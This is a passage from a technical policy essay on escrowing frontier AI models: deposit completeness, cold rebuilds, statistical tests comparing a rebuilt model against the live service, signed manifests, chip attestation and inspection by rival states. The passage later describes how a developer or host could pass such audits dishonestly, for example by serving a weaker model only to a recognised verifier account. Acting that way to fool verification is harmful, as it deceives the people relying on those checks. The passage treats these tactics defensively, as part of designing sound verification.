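For a frontier model, NVIDIA's software is the obvious case. NVIDIA (2020) barred users from copying, transferring or distributing its CUDA development kit except where the licence expressly allowed it. The current *End User License Agreement* has an attachment listing the parts developers may pass on. These are mainly libraries that finished programs need, so depositing the compilers would probably require NVIDIA's consent. The licence for NVIDIA's separate high-performance computing kit gives users no right to pass on programs compiled with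 a pre-release version. Engineers who launch new models often use pre-release software, as vLLM's did for K3, so somebody should check the compiler's licence before the image goes into escrow.

Models can also come with licence terms. Willison points out that K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. If a developer built a classifier on an open model with similar terms, a cloud company that ran the released service for a ministry could need its own agreement.

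Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* requires the depositor to obtain every third-party consent that the agent and the beneficiary will need. That is a sensible default, but the beneficiary can handle much of the licensing itself. It can accept NVIDIA's licence now, download the compilers and drivers named in the manifest, and store them with its own hashes. For paid software, it should ask for licence keys that never expire and work offline.

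### Documentation and the people who know the system

A runbook gives an operator the steps for starting, checking and repairing a system. For the imagined model, it should cover the order for starting the machines, what a healthy log looks like, and every fault the developer's staff have learned to work around. It should also contain rules for the programs that call the model. K3, for example, was trained on conversations that kept its earlier reasoning, so Moonshot AI's model card requires callers to send that reasoning back with each new turn. In the card's example, K3 generates five numbers in its reasoning and gives the user three. If the caller discards the reasoning, K3 cannot recover the other two.

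Developers tend to document such things badly. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 50 people who publish models and 95 who use them. Time pressure and technical complexity led publishers to leave documentation incomplete, and the two groups disagreed about where important details belonged. About 22 per cent of the users who answered rated working example code as critical when choosing a model, compared with 10 per cent of the publishers. The survey is small and concerns public models, but a depositor could easily misjudge what its reader needs in the same way. The manifest should give the location of every document, and each procedure should include a command that the reader can run.

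Escrow London's template also asks for the names and contact details of the staff who know the product. Being listed doesn't oblige them to help, and they may change jobs. If a developer goes bankrupt, its engineers may be free to work for the beneficiary, and the agreement can set aside money to pay them.

Help from the developer's engineers is much less certain in a government cutoff. The June directive barred even Anthropic's foreign employees from the two models, and an engineer who coached a foreign ministry through a rebuild would risk breaking the same kind of order. No contract between companies can override such an order. The developer can only promise help before a cutoff, for example by paying its engineers to train the beneficiary's staff on a smaller model that uses the same serving software, and by recording the sessions for the deposit.

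## Testing whether a deposit is complete

A manifest lists what the developer believes the system needs, and in ordinary software escrow that belief is often wrong. Iron Mountain, which used to hold source-code deposits and sell tests of them, gives three figures in its *Escrow verification services FAQ*:

- more than 76 per cent of the deposits it analysed were incomplete;
- 92 per cent needed further input from the developer before they would compile;
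- 38 per cent had no configuration or build instructions.

Iron Mountain earned money from testing, so it had a reason to make untested deposits look bad, and customers may have paid mainly for tests of deposits they already doubted. The page has no date, and NCC Group has since bought the business. An Iron Mountain press release, *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009), puts the share of incomplete deposits at 66 per cent and gives the same 92 per cent for deposits that needed the programmers' help.

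The figures are rough, but if the 76 and the 92 per cent cover the same deposits, about one deposit in six counted as complete and still would not compile without help from its developers. Finding those deposits required trying to build the program, because checking a list would not have exposed them.

### Iron Mountain's test levels, applied to a model

Iron Mountain offered a basic file check and four levels of test above it. Each has an equivalent for a model.

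| Level | Ordinary software | A frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| File list | The files are readable, free of viruses and possible to decrypt | Every file opens, and its hash matches the manifest |
| 1. Inventory | Build instructions are present, and the tester lists the compilers, libraries and hardware needed | Every component is present, down to settings such as the number of experts per token |
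| 2. Compile | The tester can rebuild the program from the deposit | The engine builds from source, loads the weights and writes sensible text (grade 1) |
| 3. Binary comparison | The rebuilt program matches the size and structure of the one the customer runs | Token numbers, activations and answers match the reference system (grade 2) |
| 4. Full usability | The rebuilt program passes test scripts in a copy of the customer's working environment | Whole jobs run with tools and filters at the agreed speed (grade 3) |

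Level 3 testing needs the most adaptation for a closed model. A customer of ordinary software has a copy of the program, so the tester can compare the rebuilt file with it, but a customer of a closed model has no copy, so the tester has to compare the rebuilt model's behaviour with the original's. Even matching files would not show that the model works, since Patodiya's rebuilt Qwen models were identical to the published ones and just as broken.

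Iron Mountain recommends a test when the escrow account opens and, for critical software, some test at every update. For a model, the file check and the token-number comparison take so little computing that the parties can repeat them whenever a prompt or setting changes. The higher levels of testing need many chips, so the parties might reserve them for a new model, a new serving engine or new hardware at the beneficiary's site.

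### A cold rebuild, step by step

Iron Mountain advises rebuilding software away from the developer's premises, because a beneficiary will probably have to do the same. For a frontier model, this means a cold rebuild, in which a team gets the model running from the deposit alone, with no network access and no help from the developer.

1. The parties choose engineers who had no part in preparing the deposit, either the beneficiary's own or a contractor's. The escrow agreement has to permit the test, because the agent may not otherwise use the deposit. Foreign engineers may also need an export licence before they can work with the weights.
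2. The escrow agent sets up an isolated site with the same chips, network cards and storage as the beneficiary's. The machines start blank, and the agent physically disconnects them from every outside network.
3. The agent copies the deposit onto the machines, checks every hash and starts a clock.
4. The team follows the runbook as written. When it gets stuck, it writes the question down before looking for an answer, then records whether the answer came from the deposit, its own work or the developer.
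5. The developer's staff stay away from the site. They answer questions only in writing, through the agent, and only after the team has worked on a problem for an agreed time, such as four hours.
6. The clock stops at the first correct answer, meaning one that agrees with the deposit's sample outputs. Sensible text is not enough, because a model with the wrong chat template also produces that.
7. The agent erases the machines and keeps the log.

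For the grid operator's imagined deposit, the log of a first attempt might look like this:

| Hours | Problem | Source of the answer | Change to the deposit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Network driver fails at start-up | Runbook | None |
| 9 | Engine looks for a licence server | Developer | Add a key that works offline |
| 14 | Fluent answers, but wrong token numbers after a tool call | Developer | Add the program that renames past calls |
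| 21 | First correct answer | | |
| 26 | Answers arrive ten times too slowly | Team's own work | Add a missing launch option |

The team got the model running, but the deposit failed the test because the team had to ask the developer for help twice. In a cutoff like that of June 2026, the developer might not have been allowed to reply. The developer should add the missing items to the deposit, and a different team should repeat the test on blank machines, because the first team now knows the developer's answers.

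The time to the first correct answer is useful for planning. If a well-prepared team needs 21 hours, an emergency team will probably need longer, and the operator has to manage without the model for at least that long.

### Replaying the live service's answers

After the rebuilt system answers a few recorded questions correctly, the verifier (whoever judges the test) has to compare it with the live service on a much wider range of prompts. The verifier should choose the prompts, send them to the live service as a customer would, and save the answers. The two systems will rarely give word-for-word the same answer because of rounding differences, so the comparison has to tolerate these differences and still reveal a wrong setting.

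Most of the methods come from work on checking whether a company that hosts an open-weight model really serves that model. The auditor tests the host's service against a copy it trusts. In a cold rebuild, the verifier uses the same statistics to test its own copy against the live service, which is now the trusted reference.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, take most of the chance out of the comparison. Many engines choose a token by adding a random number to each score and taking the largest total:

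total(i) = z(i) + T × g(i)

As before, z(i) is the token's score and T is the temperature. The term g(i) is a random number from a distribution that makes the choices follow the usual sampling probabilities. The random numbers come from a seed, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. If both systems use the same seed, they should nearly always choose the same token.

Suppose the live service scores token A at 2 and token B at 1, the temperature is 1, and the random numbers added to the scores are 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.1, so the service chooses A. A rebuild with a badly chosen number format scores the tokens at 1.7 and 1.2. With the same random numbers, its totals are 2.0 and 2.3, so it would have chosen B. The gap is the difference between the rebuild's two totals, 0.3. When both systems choose the same token, the gap is zero. A method called Token-DiFR averages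 these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average gap between systems known to be sound.

For this test, the rebuild reads the prompt and the live service's finished answer together, in one pass, and calculates what it would have chosen at each position. This takes much less computation than generating the answer. Karvonen and colleagues put the speedup at three to five times, while *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such a check takes about 1 per cent of the computation needed for generation.

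Karvonen and colleagues tested three models of 8 to 30 billion weights. With a shared seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched. They could detect a model in a 4-bit format within 300 tokens, but typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 to detect an 8-bit cache. They sometimes missed smaller faults. When they pooled results from several types of chip, the average gap for their mixture-of-experts model did not reveal a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, even after 10,000 tokens. Nor did it reveal a simulated bug that chose at random between the two most likely tokens one time in a hundred. They could detect that bug by counting only the largest gaps.

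The verifier needs the model's weights, which are available in a cold rebuild but not to outsiders testing a closed model. It also needs the live service's seeds and sampling code, unless it tests at temperature zero, where random numbers don't affect which token is chosen. Karvonen and colleagues used temperature zero to audit five companies that hosted Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. They sent each company 2,000 prompts and replayed about 500,000 tokens of its answers. Two companies' results were close to those expected from the number formats they advertised. The other three differed more, and two of those used an older chat template and system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference. The same test would detect the effect of a wrong template in a rebuild, but engineers would still have to work out which component caused it. At temperature zero, the test cannot detect a wrong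 temperature or top-p value, because neither affects the choice of token.

A replay also runs only the code that reads text, so it could look perfect even if the cache, the draft model or the kernels that write one token at a time were faulty. SGLang had a fault of this type early on with Kimi K3, in which the running summary drifted during generation. To test for such faults, the verifier can have the rebuild write answers and then replay them on the same rebuild. The tokens should match, because reading and writing are meant to perform the same arithmetic.

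The test becomes far more sensitive if the developer also records short fingerprints of the model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues also tested this method, multiplying each token's activations by a random matrix to reduce thousands of numbers to a handful while roughly preserving the distances between sets of activations. They detected a 4-bit format after two tokens by comparing fingerprints. A fingerprint of eight one-byte numbers per token would take 8 megabytes for a million tokens, compared with 1.3 terabytes for the full activations from a model with K3's dimensions. Fingerprints check the arithmetic inside the model but not the sampling, so the verifier needs both tests.

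### Comparing samples of text

A developer may refuse to record seeds or activations. In that case the verifier can collect ordinary answers from both systems and compare them statistically. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect several answers to each prompt and count the positions at which two answers have the same token. Then they calculate

distance = (average match within the live answers) + (average match within the rebuild's answers) − 2 × (average match between the two groups)

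Suppose two 50-token answers from the live service match at 12 positions on average, as do two from the rebuild, but an answer from the live service and one from the rebuild match at only 9. The distance between the systems is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. For identical systems it should be close to zero. To test whether chance could produce a 6, the verifier shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If fewer than 5 per cent of the shuffles give a distance of at least 6, the systems probably differ.

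With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median 77.4 per cent chance of detecting changes such as quantization and watermarking. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and flagged 11. Testing each endpoint cost less than a dollar. The test was weak at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, though a beneficiary would probably not notice that difference either.

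*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), however, found that on smaller models the test usually detected quantization about 5 per cent of the time, the rate at which it would flag two identical models by chance. The distance between two copies of the same model could also be large, even at a reputable host, apparently because of differences in serving software. A beneficiary with different chips could therefore rebuild the model correctly and still fail the test. The developer can reduce this risk by running the test between two of its own deployments and recording the distance for comparison.

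*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the live service, which suits a service that may soon disappear. The rebuild answers the same prompt 100 times, and the verifier orders all the answers by how unlikely their tokens are under the rebuild. If 37 of the rebuild's answers have more likely tokens than the live answer, the live answer's rank is 0.37. Over many prompts, the ranks for identical systems should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 1, the live service keeps giving answers that the rebuild would rarely give.

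In experiments on small models, this test usually detected 4-bit versions more often than the matching-token test did. Neither test could reliably detect 8-bit versions of two of the three models.

Zhu and colleagues also found a case in which the two tests disagreed. One host's copy of a Mistral model left out the space at the start of its answers. Their version of the matching test compared characters by position, so the missing space shifted all the later ones. That test flagged the host in every trial, while the rank test flagged it in 19 per cent. When they put the space back, the matching test's rate fell to 21 per cent. They count the disagreement in the rank test's favour, since the model was apparently fine. An escrow verifier would still want to know about the missing space, because it may come from a faulty tokenizer and could break a program that reads the answers. If the matching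 test fails and the rank test passes, the engineers should check the text handling before they suspect the weights.

Both tests can wrongly reject an honest host, because hosts choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words. When *API-TAIL* (2026) set the thresholds loosely enough to accept these variations, neither test could detect a host that sent 10 per cent of 200 requests to another model. The paper's own method, which counts individual answers that remain very unlikely under the claimed model, detected this at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

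This problem should be smaller in a cold rebuild, because the rebuild can use the live service's settings, which are recorded in the deposit. Partial faults can still occur, as when Anthropic misrouted some requests in 2025. If one server in ten loads the wrong configuration, a tenth of the answers will be affected, so the verifier should test each server separately.

### Comparing probabilities

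A developer can also record the probabilities that the live service gives to possible next tokens. Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, send each host 1,024 fixed prompts at temperature zero and compare its probabilities with those of the developer's own service. Their fidelity score is

F = 100 × (1 − D/Z)

D measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical. Z is a constant the researchers set using separate data. They call a host faithful if it scores 99.5 or above, drifted between 95 and 99.5, and quantized or modified below 95.

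Thirteen full-precision endpoints of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B averaged 99.7 when compared with the full-precision endpoint hosted by Cerebras, and six 8-bit endpoints averaged 92.1. The 8-bit endpoints also scored 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 9 points lower on another. These differences are rough, since the study gives the widest gap on the second test as 12.5 points in one place and 9.5 in another. Even so, comparing probabilities identified 8-bit endpoints that text comparisons might well have missed.

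*Token Arena* leaves the score undefined for a closed model that only its owner serves, because there is no other system to compare it with. A cold rebuild provides a second system. But the developer has to record the token probabilities, because customers usually see only those of the top few tokens, if any.

| Method | What the live service must provide | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Token-DiFR with a seed | Answers, seeds, sampling code | Faults in writing text, small changes of temperature |
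| Token-DiFR at temperature zero | Answers | Faults in writing text, all sampling settings |
| Activation fingerprints | Short records of activations | Sampling faults |
| Model Equality Testing | About ten answers per prompt | 8-bit formats, faults on a few servers |
| Rank test | One answer per prompt | 8-bit formats, missing spaces |
| Fidelity score | Probabilities for each token | Sampling settings |

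None of these tests exercises the classifiers, tools or scaffold properly, so grade 3 needs other evidence.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Statistical comparisons can show that two systems differ without showing how much a user would notice. For that, the verifier has to give both systems tasks. Moonshot AI released the Kimi Vendor Verifier with its K2.6 model so that users could check other companies' hosting. It consists of six checks:

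| Check | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Parameter check | Whether the service enforces the required temperature, top-p and similar settings |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, in about five minutes |
| MMMU Pro | Image preprocessing, on varied pictures |
| AIME 2025 | Very long answers, which expose cache faults and quantization damage that short tests hide |
| Tool calling | Whether the model calls tools when it should, in the right format |
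| SWE-Bench | Complete coding jobs by an agent |

A host has to pass the parameter check before starting the benchmarks. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* describes a version with 55 very short requests. The service should accept those that use the default settings and refuse those that ask for a wrong temperature, top-p, penalty or number of answers. Timeouts and server failures don't count as refusals, so a host can't pass because its service failed. A verifier could run the same kind of check on a model rebuilt from the deposit, since a wrong default there would invalidate every later test.

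Moonshot ran the whole set of checks one after another in about 15 hours, on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 chips each. That is about 240 chip-hours, a small addition to the cost of a cold rebuild, which already includes the machines. Moonshot has not published the SWE-Bench check because it depends on a sandbox. A deposit would have to include both the check and its sandbox.

The verifier should first compare the live service with itself, because a model's choices can vary from run to run. Moonshot AI's tool-calling check measures how often a host and the official service agree on when to call a tool. Its score, F1, combines the share of the host's calls that the official service also made with the share of the official service's calls that the host also made. For the K2 Thinking model, repeated runs of the official service scored only 76 per cent on average, so a beneficiary that required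 100 per cent would reject even a perfect rebuild. Moonshot therefore accepts a score above 73 per cent.

A single pass mark can also mislead. In the November 2025 results for another Kimi model, K2-0905, all 1,042 tool calls from the host Groq had the right format, but Groq's agreement with the official service was 69.5 per cent, below that model's pass mark of 80 per cent. Another host, Together, passed on agreement, but only 72 per cent of its tool calls had the right format.

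### How many tasks a benchmark needs

If a rebuild scores slightly lower than the reference on a benchmark, the verifier has to decide whether the difference is real. The number of tasks each system needs is roughly

n = 7.85 × s / d²

Here d is the smallest drop worth detecting, and s is the share of tasks on which one system succeeds and the other fails. The constant, (1.96 + 0.84)², corresponds to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real drop (80 per cent power).

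Suppose the reference solves half its tasks and the verifier wants to detect a drop to 45 per cent. If each system gets its own random set of tasks, a result from one will differ from a result from the other half the time. So s is 0.5, and n = 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.05² = 1,570 tasks for each system.

Giving both systems the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed, because some tasks are easy for both and others too hard for both. If their results differ on 20 per cent of tasks, detecting a five-point drop takes about 630 tasks. Detecting a one-point drop takes 25 times as many, so token-by-token comparisons are better for finding small differences.

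Many agent benchmarks are much smaller than this. Terminal-Bench 2.1 has 89 tasks, and at s = 0.5 a test of that size would detect the five-point drop only about one time in ten. A verifier who passed every rebuild that showed "no significant difference" would pass most of the damaged ones. The escrow agreement should name the largest acceptable drop and require enough results to rule out a bigger one. Repeating the tasks reduces the effect of luck (Moonshot averages 32 runs of AIME 2025), but it doesn't add new kinds of question.

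### How an incomplete deposit can pass

A hidden network call could make an incomplete deposit pass every comparison so far. If the rebuilt service forwards questions to the developer's servers, its answers will match the reference whether or not the deposit is complete. This could happen by accident, since a forgotten setting might send requests to a remote classifier or search service whenever one is reachable. The team should prevent it by unplugging the network cables and removing the wireless cards. It should also log every connection the software attempts, because each attempt may reveal a dependency that the manifest missed. Starting with blank machines, as the developer's trace starts with empty caches, prevents leftover files from filling a gap in the deposit.

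A developer that knows the test prompts in advance can store the answers or tune the deposited model on them. Public benchmarks carry some of this risk even with an honest developer, because their questions can end up in training data. The developer should therefore seal the deposit, and the agent should record its hashes, before the verifier writes the prompts. As similar precautions, Moonshot AI has published only half of its tool-calling test requests, and *Token Arena* changes the prompts for its speed tests every day.

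A developer that degrades the reference is harder to detect. A developer that wants to keep its best model out of escrow could deposit a weaker one. If it recognises the verifier's account, it can serve the weaker model to that account during the test, and the two systems will agree. The reference can also be wrong by accident, as it was when Fable 5's classifiers passed some testers' questions to Opus 4.8.

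Research on auditing hosts covers several ways a host could behave well only when tested. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a dishonest host could behave well only at temperature zero, where auditors can test without a seed. Zhu and colleagues point out that a host can recognise unusual test prompts and reroute them, so their tests use ordinary users' questions. Wang and colleagues designed a system in which checks and normal work reach a machine in the same format, so that its owner cannot treat them differently.

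An escrow verifier should use realistic prompts and the settings customers use, and spread its requests over several ordinary accounts and several days. It can then run the matching-token test to compare the accounts' answers. If the account the developer knows about gets different answers from the others, the verifier should not trust the reference. A developer could still degrade the service for every customer, but it would lose business. The beneficiary can guard against this too if it saved answers from its daily work before anyone proposed an escrow, when the developer had no test to prepare for.

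## Certifying completeness and what a certificate proves

A cold rebuild produces a long log, but the minister or chief executive who has to decide whether to rely on the deposit will want a single page with signatures on it. "The deposit is authentic and complete" would fit on that page, and it could mean any of four things:

- integrity: nobody has changed these files since the developer sealed them;
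- deployment: the developer uses these same files in its live service;
- execution: this software ran on this machine;
- completeness: the beneficiary needs nothing else.

A deposit can pass one of these checks and fail the others. The files can be intact while the chat template is missing. A developer can hand over a complete, working copy of a weaker model than the one it serves. A machine can correctly report that it ran the deposited engine while that engine was sending every answer to a remote classifier.

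Hashes and signatures can establish the integrity of the deposited files but not the completeness of the deposit, because a program can compute a hash only from a file that exists. If the developer forgot to list the output parser in the manifest, every hash on the list will still match. The omission appears only when somebody runs the model without the developer's help and needs the parser.

Even a successful run is evidence only about the tasks, hardware and date of that run. Suppose the grid operator's team picks 300 jobs at random from its ordinary work, and none fails because a part is missing. If one job in 100 needed a missing part, the chance of seeing no such failure in 300 jobs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The operator can therefore be fairly confident that a gap would affect fewer than one ordinary job in 100. But the 300 jobs may not include the yearly report that starts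 from scanned drawings, and the test wouldn't detect a licence key that expires next March. If the chips changed, the operator would have to repeat the test.

### Signed manifests

To sign a deposit, the developer hashes every file, lists the hashes in the manifest, and signs the list with a private key that only it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, which is a few dozen bytes long but covers terabytes of files.

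Google, working with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer, has released a stable library that signs a model's whole directory at once. Its recommended signing method is Sigstore, a set of public signing tools. With Sigstore, a developer proves its identity through an ordinary login service instead of guarding a key for years, and a public log records every signature. The log makes it hard for a developer to secretly give the escrow agent one signed version and an auditor another, since anyone could find both signatures. During a cutoff, the beneficiary may be unable to reach the log, so the deposit should include the log's record of the signature and the program that checks it.

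Google's guarantee assumes that nobody compromised the training infrastructure. If an intruder altered the weights before the developer signed them, the signature would still be valid.

### Reproducible builds

A beneficiary that has read the engine's source code still needs to know that the sealed image was built from that code. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the AI security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, recommends a fully reproducible build, in which one party builds the program and publishes the result, and the others build it from the same source and compare their files with the published ones. If the files are identical, nobody added anything during the build, and any party's copy can go into the deposit.

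Every stage, from compiling the program to packing it into an image, has to give the same result each time. Ordinary builds often fail to do this for trivial reasons, such as a tool that writes the current time into its output. The developer has to keep the timestamps, the order of the files and the version of every tool constant. The unreleased packages in vLLM's launch image for Kimi K3 would make an exact rebuild a year later even harder.

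Each builder signs the hash of its own result. If only one party controls the build, the others lose the assurance that the finished program matches the source, even if they have all read the source. When an exact rebuild is impossible, a specialist can use analysis tools to compare the program with the source, but this is slower and less certain.

The comparison does not check the build tools. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk showing that the build tools for one kind of protected program came over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have replaced them. If every party used the same corrupted compiler, they would produce the same corrupted image, and the hashes would match.

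### Reports signed by the chip

Proving which program ran requires evidence from inside the machine that ran it. Confidential computing runs a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory even the operating system cannot read. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the start-up code, the operating system and the program, and signs those hashes with a key that the manufacturer placed in the chip. This signed report is a form of attestation, a signed statement that a person or device checked a specific fact. A remote verifier compares the hashes with the ones it expects, but it has to trust that the manufacturer built the measuring hardware correctly and that nobody has extracted the key.

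A developer can also use these reports to enforce conditions, and this is the only technical way to keep safeguards on after release. The developer encrypts the weights and sets up a key server that releases the decryption key only to a machine that reports the approved software. If that software includes the safety classifiers and a beneficiary removes them, the hashes change and the server withholds the key.

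It would also remove much of the benefit of escrow. The beneficiary could not open the files it held, and it could not repair a faulty kernel, because the repaired engine would have a new hash. If the key server were in the developer's country, the government there could disable the model by shutting down the server. The escrow agent would have to run the server outside the producer state's reach and have authority to approve repairs.

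NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what its own version of this technology protects against. A data-centre administrator cannot read the program's memory, and a thief who copies the disk gets only encrypted weights. The list of exclusions is longer:

- a malicious image supplied by the model's provider;
- flaws in the software that runs the model;
- an application that records what users type;
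- a corrupt administrator of the attestation or key-release system;
- side channels, meaning leaks through clues such as timing or power use;
- physical attack.

A malicious image is the beneficiary's biggest concern. A chip's attestation that the approved image ran would be accurate even if that image hid an off switch, so the beneficiary would still need the source code and a reproducible build. Physical attack concerns the developer, since the beneficiary may have the machines to itself for years.

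Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and leave the links between accelerators out of their guide. A model of K3's size needs at least six chips, so its activations constantly travel over those links, and somebody has to check separately that the links are protected.

### Checking the weights as they load

The chip measures the software at start-up, but the weights come off the disk afterwards. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells access to models on confidential-computing hardware, describes how it closes this gap:

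1. A program cuts the weights into blocks of 4 kilobytes and hashes each one. It then hashes groups of those hashes, and repeats this until a single 32-byte root hash remains. Changing any block changes the root.
2. The operator puts the root hash into the machine's start-up settings, which the chip measures and signs.
3. While the engine loads the weights, the operating system hashes each block it reads and checks the result against the root. If a block fails, the engine gets an error instead of the data.

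Checking a signature once and then loading the files would be weaker, because someone who controls the host machine could swap the files in between. Tinfoil, the vendor, reports that its extra hashes add about 0.8 per cent to the storage, which would be 12 gigabytes for K3's published files. In its own tests, preparing the 554 gigabytes of Kimi K2 took 13 minutes and 25 seconds, which suggests about 38 minutes for K3. Loading from a fast disk took up to about 80 per cent longer, and the model then ran at full speed.

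This method could also support the deployment claim, which is otherwise the hardest to prove. If the developer ran its live service this way, customers would receive the root hash in the chip's report, and the escrow agent could compare it with the root hash of the deposited weights. Matching hashes would show, without statistics, that the deposit contains the weights behind those customers' answers. The weights could stay private, because the hash reveals nothing useful about them.

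The comparison would cover only the machines that sent reports. A developer that serves one model on three kinds of chip may use three sets of files, and the deposit would match only one of them. Tinfoil wrote that it had not seen any other provider offer such a guarantee. For a closed frontier model today, the evidence that the deposit matches the deployed model would therefore be the developer's signed statement and the output comparisons described in the section on testing.

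### Inspectors from rival states

People have to witness the cold rebuild and sign its log. If the beneficiary is an ally, its engineers can attend. But two states that distrust each other might share one deposit, or the producer state might send inspectors to make sure nobody copies the weights. The rebuild then has to convince people who are not allowed to see the weights or the code.

It could run like this:

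1. The states choose a neutral site, and their inspectors examine it during construction. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this at nuclear plants to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests similar checks for data centres, and cameras to show that nobody tampers with the chips or the verification equipment.
2. The inspectors agree on a short, open test program, which every state builds for itself and compares. It passes prompts to the model and prints nothing except scores and running times.
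3. The developer delivers the weights and engine in encrypted form. The chips report the hashes of the test program and the engine, and the key server then releases the key. The inspectors know the engine only by its hash, but the test program is its sole route to the outside.
4. Each state opens the sealed prompts that it wrote in advance, and the program runs them.
5. All the inspectors sign the scores and the hashes, and the agent erases the machines.

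NVIDIA takes a similar view of commercial deals, in which the parties agree on signed files, measured builds and permitted network connections instead of reading each other's code. It adds that high-stakes uses may still need a source review.

| Party | Can check for itself | Still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | The building, the cabling, the test program | The chip's manufacturer, and that nobody has opened a chip |
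| Beneficiary | The scores on its own prompts | That the engine it has not read contains no off switch |
| Developer and producer state | That only the approved code ran | That the hosts cannot read the weights through side channels |

A state would find it hard to trust a manufacturer based in a rival country. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe much the same method for states that want to test each other's models, and warn that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. They call computing infrastructure that all sides trust "a tall order", though they think physical inspection can often make up for weak technology. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more hopeful, and expect that a few years of serious work could produce special verification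 hardware and a data centre that rival states have jointly verified.

An escrow test is easier than most of the cases these researchers consider, because it needs only a few dozen chips for a few days, while monitoring a country's AI development means watching every large data centre. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar point about chips with tamper-resistant verification hardware. If such chips are scarce, states could reserve them for testing finished models.

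However, secrecy makes a failed test nearly useless, because people who cannot see the code cannot find out what went wrong. The rivals' inspectors should therefore come only after a vetted team with full access has completed an ordinary cold rebuild.

### Who should sign

No single party knows enough to sign for all four claims, and each has a reason to shade the truth.

| Signer | What it knows best | Why others might doubt it |
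|---|---|---|
| Developer | What its live service runs | It wants to look complete, and may not know what its own servers supply |
| Escrow agent | The hashes, and who has had access | It may earn money from the developer, or lack the skill to judge a model |
| Beneficiary | Whether its engineers managed without help | It may report a fault to obtain more, such as the source code |
| Joint team | The whole rebuild | It takes longer to agree, and any member can hold up the result |

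The certificate should be divided among several signers. The developer signs for deployment, because a false statement there exposes it to a lawsuit. The agent signs for integrity. A joint team of the beneficiary's engineers and an independent contractor signs for completeness, with the chips' reports attached as evidence of execution. If team members disagree, the certificate should include both views.

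### The domain-name precedent

Internet domain names already have a working system that divides these duties. A company called a registry keeps the master list of names under one ending, such as .com. If it failed with the only copy, every website under that ending would be at risk. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names, therefore requires registries to put their data in escrow. It chose Iron Mountain as its first escrow agent in 2001, according to ICANNWiki's *Iron Mountain*. Under ICANN's *Base Registry Agreement* (2026), a new registry must start complying with the escrow requirement within fourteen days of its ending going live.

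The detailed rules appear in a part of the contract called Specification 2. The version in ICANN (2026), an agreement with the company VeriSign, sets this routine:

- The registry sends a full deposit every Sunday, and on other days either a full deposit or the changes since the last one.
- With each deposit, it sends a written statement that it has inspected the contents and that they are "complete and accurate". The escrow agent may not write this statement on its behalf.
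- The agent checks the format and completeness within 24 hours and reports the result to ICANN. Any discrepancy makes the deposit incomplete.
- The agent keeps each deposit for a year in a locked facility, and an outside auditor may inspect its work.
- The agent hands everything to ICANN within 24 hours if the registry goes bankrupt, loses its contract or suffers certain other failures.

Failing to make good deposits is itself a ground for release. If the agent finds a Sunday deposit bad or missing, and the registry does not fix the problem within seven days of ICANN's warning, ICANN can claim all the deposits.

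The format is public as well. *Registry Data Escrow Specification* (Lozano, 2020), the internet standard RFC 8909, defines a deposit as the minimum data that another party needs to resume operations. A different registry should be able to rebuild the service without the original one's help, which is the same standard as a cold rebuild. The specification bars login credentials from the deposit and recommends that the agent check whether the contents are "meaningful", as well as whether they arrived intact. A companion standard, the IETF's *Domain Name Registration Data (DNRD) Objects Mapping*, lists minimum tests, in which the agent checks that the record count matches the number in the deposit's header, that every contact linked to a domain name is present, and that the deposit's date is not in the future.

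These tests work because a registry's data is a closed set of records that refer to one another. If a domain name points to contact 812 and there is no contact 812, a simple program finds the gap. The registry that takes over also has its own registry software, so it needs only the data.

A model has neither advantage. No standard lists every kind of file it needs, and the weights contain no pointer to a missing chat template or a renaming step on the developer's server. No other company runs the same software. A registry's records are also either right or wrong, whereas a model with a slightly wrong part still produces plausible text. ICANN also has power over registries because they depend on its contract to stay in business, while a beneficiary has no such hold over a frontier developer.

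Much of the routine would still carry over to frontier models. Developers could agree on a fixed layout for deposits, with a header giving the number of tensors, grammars and test conversations. Each deposit could carry a date and a new signed statement, and the agent could check the deposit within a day. A developer would be unlikely to accept terms that released its best model after one late upload, but a late or faulty deposit could suspend the certificate until the developer fixed the problem.

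### A specimen certificate

The certificate below and the grid operator's deposit it covers are invented. The certificate follows a second cold rebuild, done after the developer added the items missing from the first.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Manifest 3 and its root hash. Reference system as of 1 February 2027. Text and tool calls only |
| Grade | 2 (behaves as the same model). Grade 3 not tested |
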